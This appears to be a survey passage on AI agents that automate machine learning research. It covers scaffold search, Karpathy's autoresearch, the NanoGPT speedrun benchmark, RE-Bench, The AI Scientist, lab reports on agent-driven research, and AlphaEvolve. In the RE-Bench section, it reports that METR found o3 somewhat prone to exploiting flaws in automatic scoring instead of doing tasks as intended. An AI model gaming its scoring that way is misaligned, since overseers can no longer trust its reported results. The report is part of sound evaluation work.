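The Darwin Gödel Machine still relied on a fixed procedure, written by people, to turn test logs into a proposal. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too, and applied the system to tasks other than coding. Its accuracy at predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for an existing reviewing agent. The first agent scored 0% because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing that.

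The researchers also tested whether the system had become better at improving agents. They took the component that writes changes to agents, which had developed during earlier runs on paper review and robot training, and froze it. They then used it to improve agents that grade solutions to olympiad problems. In 50 rounds it raised accuracy from 0% to 62%, while the original component's typical run stayed at 0%. This experience gave the search a head start, but there is little sign that it raised the final result. In a longer test, where the component could keep changing, systems with the experience reached 64% after 200 rounds and systems without it reached 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

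### Why strong agents are harder to improve

Many scaffold searches report their results on the same tasks that guided the search, including Meta-Harness on TerminalBench-2, where it reached 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* tested a similar method on new tasks. The evolved scaffolds averaged 63.2% over three models, the same as the starting scaffold. In another test, where all methods had the same budget and could not see the correct results, the evolved scaffolds scored 67.4%, while making five independent attempts and letting the model choose one scored 72.3%. The search ran for only five rounds, but these results are good evidence that some reported gains came from extra attempts or from fitting the scaffold to particular tasks.

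Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, give a simple reason why strong agents are hard to improve. Let p be the share of tasks an agent already solves, r the share of its failures that a new scaffold fixes, and q the share of its successes that the scaffold breaks:

Change in score = (1 − p)r − pq

Suppose a scaffold fixes 30% of an agent's failures and breaks 10% of its successes. An agent that solves 20% of tasks without the scaffold gains 24 percentage points and loses 2. An agent that solves 80% gains 6 and loses 8, so the scaffold makes it slightly worse.

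Xia and colleagues tested scaffolds on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which solved 73.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a recent coding benchmark. A scaffold from their reproduction of Meta-Harness gained 12.7 points on tasks the model had previously failed but lost 16.8 on tasks it had previously solved. Their own method compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, then writes advice that appears only in particular situations, such as when the agent is about to finish. It learned from 100 separate tasks and raised the DeepSWE score to 76.4%, above the 74.0% that GPT-6 Astra scored with a standard scaffold.

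The method raised scores by 1.1 to 7.9 points across three models and two benchmarks. The largest gain took Qwen3.8-Flash-Next from 55.8% to 63.7% in its developer's own scaffold, but the same model scored 65.5% in a simple general-purpose scaffold with no search.

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) also found in *HarnessOpt-Bench* that weak scaffolds improve much more than strong ones. They gave five frontier models a basic scaffold to improve for each of four benchmarks, then tested the revised scaffolds on hidden tasks. The middle column below shows the best average result from 15 combinations of model and coding tool, calculated from the published gains.

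| Benchmark | Starting scaffold | Best model-designed scaffold | Best ready-made scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (company documents) | 34% | 78% | 73% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research) | 46% | 76% | 70% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 24% | 45% | 61% |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 0% | 45% | 51% |

The models beat the best ready-made scaffold on two benchmarks and fell short of it on the other two. The ready-made scaffolds were not tuned for these tasks, so they set a moderate standard.

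Unfamiliar games leave more room for improvement. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* also let agents rewrite their memory, instructions and tools while they played the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, whose rules players have to work out. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 out of 100, compared with 43.3 when it could only refine its play. Each game got its own scaffold, so the result was a better way of learning one game rather than a reusable design.

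### Deciding how much to think

A scaffold can also control how much computation a model uses to answer a question. A common method is to have the model solve a problem 64 times and take the most frequent answer, which wastes computation if the first ten attempts already agree. In *LLMs Improving LLMs* (May 2026), Zheng, Liu and colleagues had Claude Code write a better rule for when to start another attempt, continue one, check its current answer, abandon it or stop altogether.

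To make the tests cheap, they collected 128 attempts at each problem in advance, along with the answer each attempt would have given if stopped at regular points. Claude's programs then replayed these records instead of running the model again. Once the records were collected, five rounds of search took 160 minutes and cost $39.90.

On two mathematics competitions that the search had not used, the low-token setting of the final program used 69.5% fewer tokens than 64 full attempts, with nearly the same average accuracy (45.3% versus 45.2%). Accuracy rose by 4.3 points for one of the four Qwen3 models tested and fell slightly for the other three. The token reduction was smaller, roughly 35%, compared with an existing human-designed method that stops once enough answers agree and was about as accurate.

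People made the search manageable by choosing the five possible actions and requiring each program to have a single adjustable setting. Without that requirement, Claude wrote programs that stopped too early, and average accuracy on the three competitions fell from 53.1% to 49.0%.

### Changing the underlying model

A scaffold can make a model check its work, try again or use a tool, but how well it works still depends on the model's abilities. Hu and colleagues suspect that their gains in science were small because GPT-3.5 did not know enough to answer the questions. On the ARC puzzles, their best scaffold raised GPT-3.5's score from 6.0% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 13.7%. Claude Sonnet scored 25.3% with only the ordinary reasoning. It reached 48.3% with one of the discovered scaffolds, so the gains from a better model and a better scaffold can add up.

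They do not always add up. Zhang and colleagues took the best agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine and replaced the model inside them.

| Benchmark | Model solving the tasks | Starting scaffold | Discovered scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
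| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements carry over between models. The SWE-bench results support this, especially with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the Polyglot results mostly do not. On Polyglot, the search more than doubled o3-mini's score, while both Claude models scored higher than o3-mini with the starting scaffold and gained only about one point from the new one. The discovered scaffold probably made up for weaknesses that the Claude models did not have.

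Later results are also mixed. Lee and colleagues used Meta-Harness to design a method for looking up similar solved problems. The method raised scores on olympiad-level mathematics for all five models they tried, by 4.7 points on average, but a standard keyword search raised them by 3.4 points. The scaffolds in HarnessOpt-Bench kept only part of their gain when Ursekar and colleagues ran them with models not used in the search.

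Scaffold search is therefore the clearest case of a language model producing a better general-purpose system through repeated design and testing. But nearly all of the system's knowledge and skill comes from a network that people designed and trained. The code that an agent rewrites could in principle include a script for training a new network, but Zhang and colleagues left that for future work because it would take too much computation.

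## Agents tested on set machine learning research tasks

Small networks train quickly enough for an agent to rewrite a training script and see the effect within minutes. Several tests use this to measure how well agents do machine learning research. They give every agent the same goal, starting code and budget, and some compare the agents with people on the same work. Unlike an open search, which shows only how good the best design was, a set task also shows how good the agent is. But the tasks need a quick, reliable score, which rules out much of what a researcher does.

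### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program that lets a coding agent improve the training of a language model with about 50 million parameters. The agent may edit only one file, which contains the network, the optimizer and the training loop. It may not change the file that prepares the data and measures the result. A person writes the agent's instructions in a third file. Each round has four steps:

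1. The agent reads the current script and the earlier results, then makes one change.
2. The script trains the network for five minutes.
3. The software measures bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of unseen text. Lower is better, and the score allows comparisons between models with different vocabularies.
4. If the score improved, the agent keeps the change. If not, it restores the previous version.

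The loop then repeats without waiting for a person. In the run Karpathy used to announce the project, the agent kept 15 changes from 83 experiments, according to Garry's List. A two-day run of 700 experiments yielded 20 improvements, Fortune (2026) reported.

Some of these improvements could be luck. Suppose none of the 83 changes had any effect and the scores varied only by chance. The k-th change would set a new record with probability 1/(k + 1), because the k changes and the starting script would be equally likely to have the best score. Adding up these probabilities gives about 4 records in 83 experiments and about 6 in 700. The agent found more than that, but the rule for keeping changes doesn't separate real improvements from lucky ones.

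Testing the changes on another model gives better evidence. Karpathy applied the 20 changes to a larger model, and the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 according to the Bitcoin Street Journal (2026). The project's leaderboard, which Mintlify reproduces, started at 3.04 hours in late January, so earlier work had already saved about an hour.

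The notable finds in that run were closer to corrections than to inventions. For example, Karpathy's attention code lacked a scaling factor, and one set of weights had no regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values. A second run cut the time to 1.65 hours and did change the architecture. In a comment on Hacker News, Karpathy wrote that the agent mostly tuned settings but also added a "smear gate", which mixes some of the previous token into each token, and a new skip connection, which carries information past several layers. The agent chose and implemented the changes, but Karpathy had told it to look for ideas in the code of another project, the NanoGPT speedrun.

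### How much of the gain comes from architecture

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) uses autoresearch as its "architecture design" task, but the agent may also change the optimizer, batch size and training schedule, so a better score doesn't show that it found a better architecture. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of Claude Sonnet agents made seven successful changes of three kinds: more training steps in the five minutes, more parameters, and better use of each step. One change reduced the iterations in part of the optimizer from five to four.

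*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) separates the effects of architecture and tuning, using a smaller version of autoresearch with about 8.6 million parameters. Some GPT-5.4 agents could change anything in the script, while others could change only settings such as the learning rate and batch size. Each run had about 100 experiments. On English text, the starting script scored 1.153 bits per byte, tuning alone reached 1.147, and the unrestricted agents reached 1.123. Changes to the architecture therefore accounted for about 81% of the gain.

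The most useful changes were familiar ones, such as letting all the attention heads share one set of keys and values, and replacing the squared activation function with a gated feed-forward layer. The agents did not search significantly more efficiently than software that picked the depth, width, number of heads, activation function and attention type at random, although each method was run only three to five times. When Wijaya repeated the experiment on written formulas for drug molecules, tuning alone did better than the full search.

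Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, compared agents with conventional tuning software on the original task. The software could adjust 14 settings in the script but could not write code. Every method had three runs and 24 hours of training time, enough for roughly 300 or more experiments.

| Method | What it could change | Language model | Average best score (bits per byte) |
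|---|---|---|---|
| Starting script | Nothing | None | 0.991 |
| Random search | 14 settings | None | 0.9873 |
| Conventional tuner (TPE) | 14 settings | None | 0.9768 |
| Agent | 14 settings | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 |
| Agent | The whole script | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 |
| Agent | The whole script | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 |
| Tuner and language model together | 14 settings | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

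Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the agents did worse than the best conventional tuner. Opus 4.6 trailed it by only 0.0002, about a tenth of the variation between runs, so the two effectively tied. That is still a poor result for the agent, which could have rewritten the whole network, while the tuner only chose 14 values. The best method was a hybrid in which the tuner proposed every experiment and Claude could override it 30% of the time.

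This result and the 81% figure seem to conflict because the two studies distinguish architecture from tuning differently. The 14 settings include the network's depth, its width relative to depth, the size of its attention heads and which layers attend only to nearby tokens, and Wijaya counts changes like these as architecture. Both results are consistent with agents getting much of their gain by resizing and rearranging a known design. Wijaya also shrank the starting network to fit a slower chip without optimizing it again, which probably left more room for structural changes.

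The number of attempts also matters. *AgentHPOBench* (2026) gives agents and conventional tuners only five attempts each, and the stronger agents generally beat the tuners. This fits the Sony researchers' view that a language model's prior knowledge helps most when there are few attempts.

The best autoresearch score in these studies is 0.968 bits per byte, which Pepe and colleagues reported in the AIRA project with Claude Opus 4.5. This is well below the 0.9770 that the newer Opus 4.6 averaged in the table above, but scores from different laboratories are hard to compare because a model can train on more text in five minutes on a faster chip. The time limit also favors changes that suit one particular chip.

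### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, the record fell from 45 minutes to under three. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned this history into 19 tasks. In each one, an agent starts with the code of one record and tries to match the next. The score is the share of the human improvement that the agent recovers:

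Share recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − next human time)

If people had cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reached 9, it would score 50%.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. With pseudocode for the change (an outline of the code in near-English), o3-mini recovered about 40%. The best result, 46%, came from o3-mini with pseudocode, a text description and a short paper about the change. So even when the agents were told what to do, they usually failed to achieve the full human speedup.

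The benchmark also allows independent attempts to be compared with iterated ones, a control that most architecture searches lack. Each agent had about 20 attempts, which it could make independently or use to fix and improve earlier ones. The table shows o3-mini's results with different hints.

| Hints | Independent attempts | Loop with repair and improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 40% | 43% |
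| Text description | 22% | 17% |
| Short paper | 17% | 25% |
| Pseudocode and text | 27% | 37% |
| All three | 24% | 46% |

The loop helped most when the agent had a lot of information to turn into working code. The version with no hints is closest to discovery, because the agent has to find the improvement itself. In that version, independent attempts did about as well as the loops, but all the scores were so low that the test had little chance of detecting a difference.

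Zhao and colleagues also gave o3-mini all the hints and had it build on its own code from one task to the next. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started the second task from the human code, it recovered about 60% of that improvement. A long search for an architecture has the same problem, since each new design inherits the weaknesses of the designs it builds on.

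These scores are out of date, because the models tested (DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) are all from 2025. AI systems have since improved the record in the actual competition. *Aster* (2026) describes an agent that reduced it from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight rounds, after two other AI systems had made improvements of 0.9% and 1.3%. The agent rewrote low-level GPU code to use memory better and avoid repeating calculations. This takes skill, and the result was faster than anything people had submitted, but the architecture stayed the same. Together, the three AI contributions cut training time by about 4%, while the competition as a whole has made training about 28 times as fast.

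METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, has also begun to use the speedrun as evidence. In an April note, it argues that public records like these are useful because they let people compare agents' contributions with human progress over time (METR, 2026).

### RE-Bench

METR's own benchmark, RE-Bench, covers a wider range of work. Agents and human experts get up to eight hours for each of its seven open-ended research engineering tasks. According to CodeSOTA's *RE-Bench*, the leading agents of late 2024 stopped improving after about two hours, while the experts kept improving. At the time, this suggested that agents were good at quick gains but poor at long projects.

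Newer models have largely overturned that. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists success rates from METR's published logs, with each attempt marked as a success or a failure.

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 9% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

The list ends with models from early 2026, and the top score leaves later models almost no room to improve. Progress was less steady than the table suggests, since GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded only 25% of the time, less often than the older GPT-5.

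RE-Bench was designed to measure how good each solution is, and reducing its scores to pass or fail discards most of that information. Opus 4.6's 97% success rate therefore does not mean that it does research as well as an expert 97% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed only 3% of the time, yet METR described its AI research abilities on some of the tasks as impressive. Automatic scoring can also reward cheating. METR found o3 somewhat prone to exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended.

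### The AI Scientist

In all of these tests, people choose the problem, whereas The AI Scientist, developed by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, is meant to choose its own. *The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced the system as a fully automated way to go from an idea to a written paper, and *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) added a more open-ended search. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes both versions.

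In the template mode, people supply working code for a small experiment, such as training a transformer on Shakespeare. The system proposes variations, searches the literature and discards ideas that look too similar to published work. It then runs up to five experiments on an idea, with up to four attempts to repair each one, and writes a paper from its notes.

The open-ended mode needs only a broad topic, and the system writes the code from scratch. It first gets a basic version working, then tunes it, tests the main idea, and removes parts to see which matter. At each stage it builds a tree of experiments by repairing some that failed and extending the most promising of the others. A language model picks the best experiment as the starting point for the next stage.

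In 2025 the researchers submitted three papers from the open-ended mode to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold and in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The organizers said it would very probably have been accepted, but the team withdrew it before the final decision, as agreed in advance. The other two papers did not meet the acceptance threshold.

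The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so the chance that at most one of three average papers would be accepted was about 22%. The result is therefore compatible with the system writing average workshop papers, or somewhat worse ones. The researchers reviewed all three papers themselves and judged that none was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

People also selected among the system's outputs. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) explains that the team gave the system the workshop's broad topic, looked through the finished papers and submitted the three they considered best. Lu and colleagues add that they picked the most promising outputs at earlier stages too. They argue that this only saved money, because the system would have produced the same three papers anyway, along with others. That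 is true, but someone would still have had to find those three among the rest. The system wrote a paper that could pass review, but it did not show that it could tell which of its papers would pass.

The successful paper tested a training method rather than a new architecture. The method was meant to teach networks to combine familiar parts in new ways, and the paper reported that it did not work. That result suited a workshop devoted to negative results, but finding a better architecture requires an idea that works.

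There is some evidence that more experiments lead to better papers. An automated reviewer gave higher scores when the system ran more experiments per paper or used newer language models. The reviewer agreed with real conference decisions about as well as human reviewers agree with one another. But it accepted 52% of recent papers that the conference had rejected, so higher scores are only a rough sign of better research.

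### Choosing what to build

Discovering an architecture requires working code, which agents have become very good at writing. It also requires tuning, which agents can do with help from conventional software. These abilities make a good idea less likely to fail because of a bug or a bad learning rate, but they do not supply the idea.

METR (2026) found a similar divide in a June progress report on agents inside AI companies. Agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but they were much weaker at tasks that needed strategic judgment. The AI Scientist's results also fit this pattern, since Lu and colleagues list naive or underdeveloped ideas among its common failures. However, they also list faulty code and poor experimental methods, and the models they used are from 2025 or earlier.

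A loop like autoresearch can also prevent an agent from developing a good idea. Suppose a new mechanism needs three changes that help only in combination, and the agent has a 1 in 20 chance of finding each one. It would need 60 experiments on average if it could keep each correct change as it found it, but 8,000 if it had to discard every change that didn't improve the score, because it would then have to get all three right at once. An agent that understands how the changes fit together can write them in a single edit, but then the discovery depends more on its understanding than on the loop. An archive that keeps some worse versions, like the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine, would also help.

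Short tests add to the difficulty because they favor designs that learn quickly at the start. Wijaya trained 20 networks on drug molecules for five minutes and for two hours, and the rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.54.

Of these tests, the speedrun without hints comes closest to measuring discovery. People have already found at least one improvement for every task, so an agent can't fail simply because there was nothing to find. Many of the improvements concern the optimizer or the hardware, but researchers could test architecture discovery the same way, by giving an agent an older design, hiding what came next, and checking whether it finds the next step or an equally good one. The agent's training data would have to end before people published the answer, which is difficult to arrange for current models and well-known designs.

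## What AI companies report about automated research

Agents inside AI companies work on whatever tasks researchers give them, including ones whose results can't be scored quickly, and they have far more computing power than any of the published searches. Since September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have released figures on this work. The figures show that agents do a large and growing amount of the work in AI research, but they provide little evidence about whether agents or researchers think of new architectures. Because the figures come from ordinary work rather than controlled experiments, it is also hard to separate the effect of the agents from everything else that changed at the same time.

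### Agent time and human decisions at OpenAI

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

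OpenAI calculates its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays by adding up the hours that all its agents run and counting every eight hours as a workday. That is 24.8 hours of agent time, often from several agents running at once (eWeek, *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, 2026). Fortune (2026) described the figure as more than three days of research output for every day that people work, but it measures running time, not output. So an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total, while one that does a day's human work in ten minutes adds about a fiftieth of a workday.

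OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the total. That small share is only weak evidence that people still do most of the planning. A decision takes a few sentences and a program takes thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents made most of the decisions. OpenAI is more informative when it states directly that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

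OpenAI measured success by having another agent classify each task's outcome. The results cover only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish. That probably favors tasks like fixing a bug over tasks like proposing a better architecture block, which may take weeks of training to evaluate. Over the six months before the report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a small clarification or the idea that made the task work, and the published figures do not separate the two.

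### How delegation affects the success rate

In November, OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimates how often agents succeed without intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. A company needs such code before it can offer a model with a new architecture.

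OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. Suppose researchers delegated only the two kinds of task above, and the agents' success rates stayed at 79% for monitoring and 25% for the other kind. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall rate would rise from 30% to 47%. The success rate can also understate improvement, because researchers may trust better agents with harder work. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks.

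The 46% is also a share of only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over to agents. Researchers presumably keep much of the work that they expect agents to do badly, which may well include choosing a direction for a new architecture.

The success rate on single tasks overstates an agent's chance of finishing a long project. If a project needed five two-to-four-hour tasks in a row, and each succeeded independently 46% of the time, an agent would complete all five unaided only 2% of the time. At the March rate, it would have done so 0.06% of the time, so doubling the success rate on single tasks makes the project about 32 times as likely to succeed. A research loop can tolerate more failures than this, because it can discard a failed design and try another.

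OpenAI's researchers seem to find the agents valuable despite these failures. In a survey reported by EconoTimes, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that interviewed researchers still criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop".

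### Faster progress at Anthropic

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Anthropic estimates the share of its research and development that AI performs. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude led a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The estimate weights each task by the time a person would need and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate, so the two figures are not comparable.

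METR, an outside group, drew on confidential information from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation for Anthropic's speedup. OpenAI's models had a similar speedup in 2024, when companies began to train models to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful answers. Agents were too weak then to have caused it. Anthropic's speedup was about the same size and came in late 2025, so it may have come from the same change in training, made later. METR had access to evidence that nostalgebraist did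 not, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check which explanation fits better.

### Algorithmic progress without a new architecture

Algorithms have recently contributed a great deal to AI progress. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, released data on how the company's models have improved in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set performance records, with less than 10²⁶ operations, and Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. That limit is less than three times the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

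Progress in software can come from changes outside the architecture, so it doesn't necessarily mean progress in architecture. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Its examples include rotary embeddings, a part of the architecture that encodes each token's position, as well as filtering the training data, which leaves the architecture unchanged.

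Kaplan's data show that the other contributions can be large. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, even though GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. A better block should usually lower pretraining loss, so these gains probably came from later training, which includes reinforcement learning.

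Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining results barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. Better architectures could have contributed, but so could more computation, better data or a better optimizer. The timing fits OpenAI's growing use of agents, but it doesn't show which of these factors changed or whether a person or an agent thought of the change.

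### Why compute limits a research loop

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish still considers compute an important foundation of AI research. OpenAI's September report describes it as a "gating factor". This may seem odd when agents can write proposals so cheaply. But a loop has to pay for each test as well as each proposal:

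Designs tested = budget / (cost of a proposal + cost of a test)

Each Genesys proposal, including its code, cost about $29. Wang and colleagues took about 18 hours on one H100 to test each design at 100 million parameters, which would cost $36 at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. If proposals became free, the same budget would pay for testing 1.8 times as many designs at this size.

At larger sizes, free proposals would barely reduce the cost of a test. If researchers increase the training text in proportion to model size, a model with 100 times the parameters takes 10,000 times the computation. A test at 10 billion parameters would then take 180,000 chip-hours and cost $360,000, so eliminating the $29 proposal would save less than 0.01%.

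Tests also take time. If each test takes a week and each proposal builds on the last result, a loop can complete at most 52 rounds a year, no matter how many agents it uses. More chips allow more designs to be tested per round, but they shorten a round only if they also make the training run faster.

Testing small models, the obvious solution, can miss gains that grow with scale, as the transformer's did. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. The largest runs in Genesys and ASI-Arch used about 10²⁰ operations.

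OpenAI's researchers appear to have more experiments to run than chips to run them on. In August, new security restrictions limited work on the company's Astra models, and the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved other models' experiments onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The number of experiments per researcher has reached a record this year, but OpenAI's computing power grew over the same period, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

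Compute may be a weaker limit than this suggests. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute needed to develop 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The requirements of the more compute-intensive ones doubled every year, but Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone probably would not slow innovation dramatically. However, the catalog covers only innovations that succeeded, and a search also uses compute on ideas that fail.

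Agents can ease the limit by choosing better experiments, stopping bad runs early and making each run more efficient. The clearest examples of model proposals used in production are those that make runs more efficient.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves programs through a research loop. People supply a program and software that scores it. Gemini models propose changes, the software tests them, and an evolutionary algorithm picks which versions to develop further. *Agentic System for Harder Problems* describes the loop as an improvement on asking a model to solve a hard problem in one attempt.

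One result was a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers. It had been in production for over a year by the time of the announcement, and it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another was a faster kernel (the low-level code that performs one operation on a chip) for Gemini. Google Cloud reports that the new kernel was 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the old one had taken up only about 5% of training time.

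The kernel implements an operation in Gemini's architecture. A faster kernel does the same calculation in less time, so the architecture stays the same. Engineers can therefore check the new kernel in minutes by comparing its output and speed with the old one's.

Google offered cloud customers a private preview of AlphaEvolve in December 2025. It became generally available in July 2026, according to an update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). The later results in the table come from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

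| What people used AlphaEvolve to improve | Reported result | New neural architecture? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling in Google's data centers | Recovers 0.7% of computing resources | No |
| A kernel for Gemini | 23% faster; training time down 1% | No |
| A circuit in Google's next AI chips | Built into the chip | No |
| One of Klarna's largest transformers | Training twice as fast, with better quality | Not stated |
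| A network for managing power grids | Usable solutions up from 14% to over 88% | Not stated |

The Klarna and power-grid results could involve architecture changes, since quality improved as well as speed, but better training settings could have the same effect. Google DeepMind also mentions "rapidly advancing neural network building blocks" among AlphaEvolve's uses. That sounds like architecture search, but the company gives no design, score or model.

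### Who designed the current frontier models

Neither OpenAI's September report nor Google DeepMind's 2026 account of AlphaEvolve names a frontier model whose architecture an AI proposed. The closest statement comes from OpenAI's November interviews. According to The Rundown AI, researchers credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. The pretraining insights could concern the architecture, the data or the optimizer, and "helped generate" doesn't specify how much Codex contributed.

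The lack of a clearer statement is only weak evidence that no such model exists, because companies keep their designs secret. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. When OpenAI published its pretraining results, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". IT之家 notes that labs usually keep even their training compute secret for competitive reasons. A new architecture would be much more useful to a rival than pretraining results or compute figures.

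The lack of an announcement is stronger evidence against AI-designed architectures if companies would be likely to announce one. Suppose someone starts with a 30% credence that a frontier model already uses an architecture proposed by AI. If the company would have announced this with 20% probability, hearing nothing should lower that credence to about 26%. With an 80% probability, it should fall to about 8%. Google publicized its faster kernel without releasing Gemini's design, so a company could also announce an AI-designed architecture while keeping the details secret.

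Anyone can inspect the architecture of an open-weight model, but the code doesn't show whether a person or an AI had the idea for it. Outsiders depend on developers' accounts for that. The *ZGCM-1* team, for example, rated its agents as less autonomous in designing the architecture than in running experiments.
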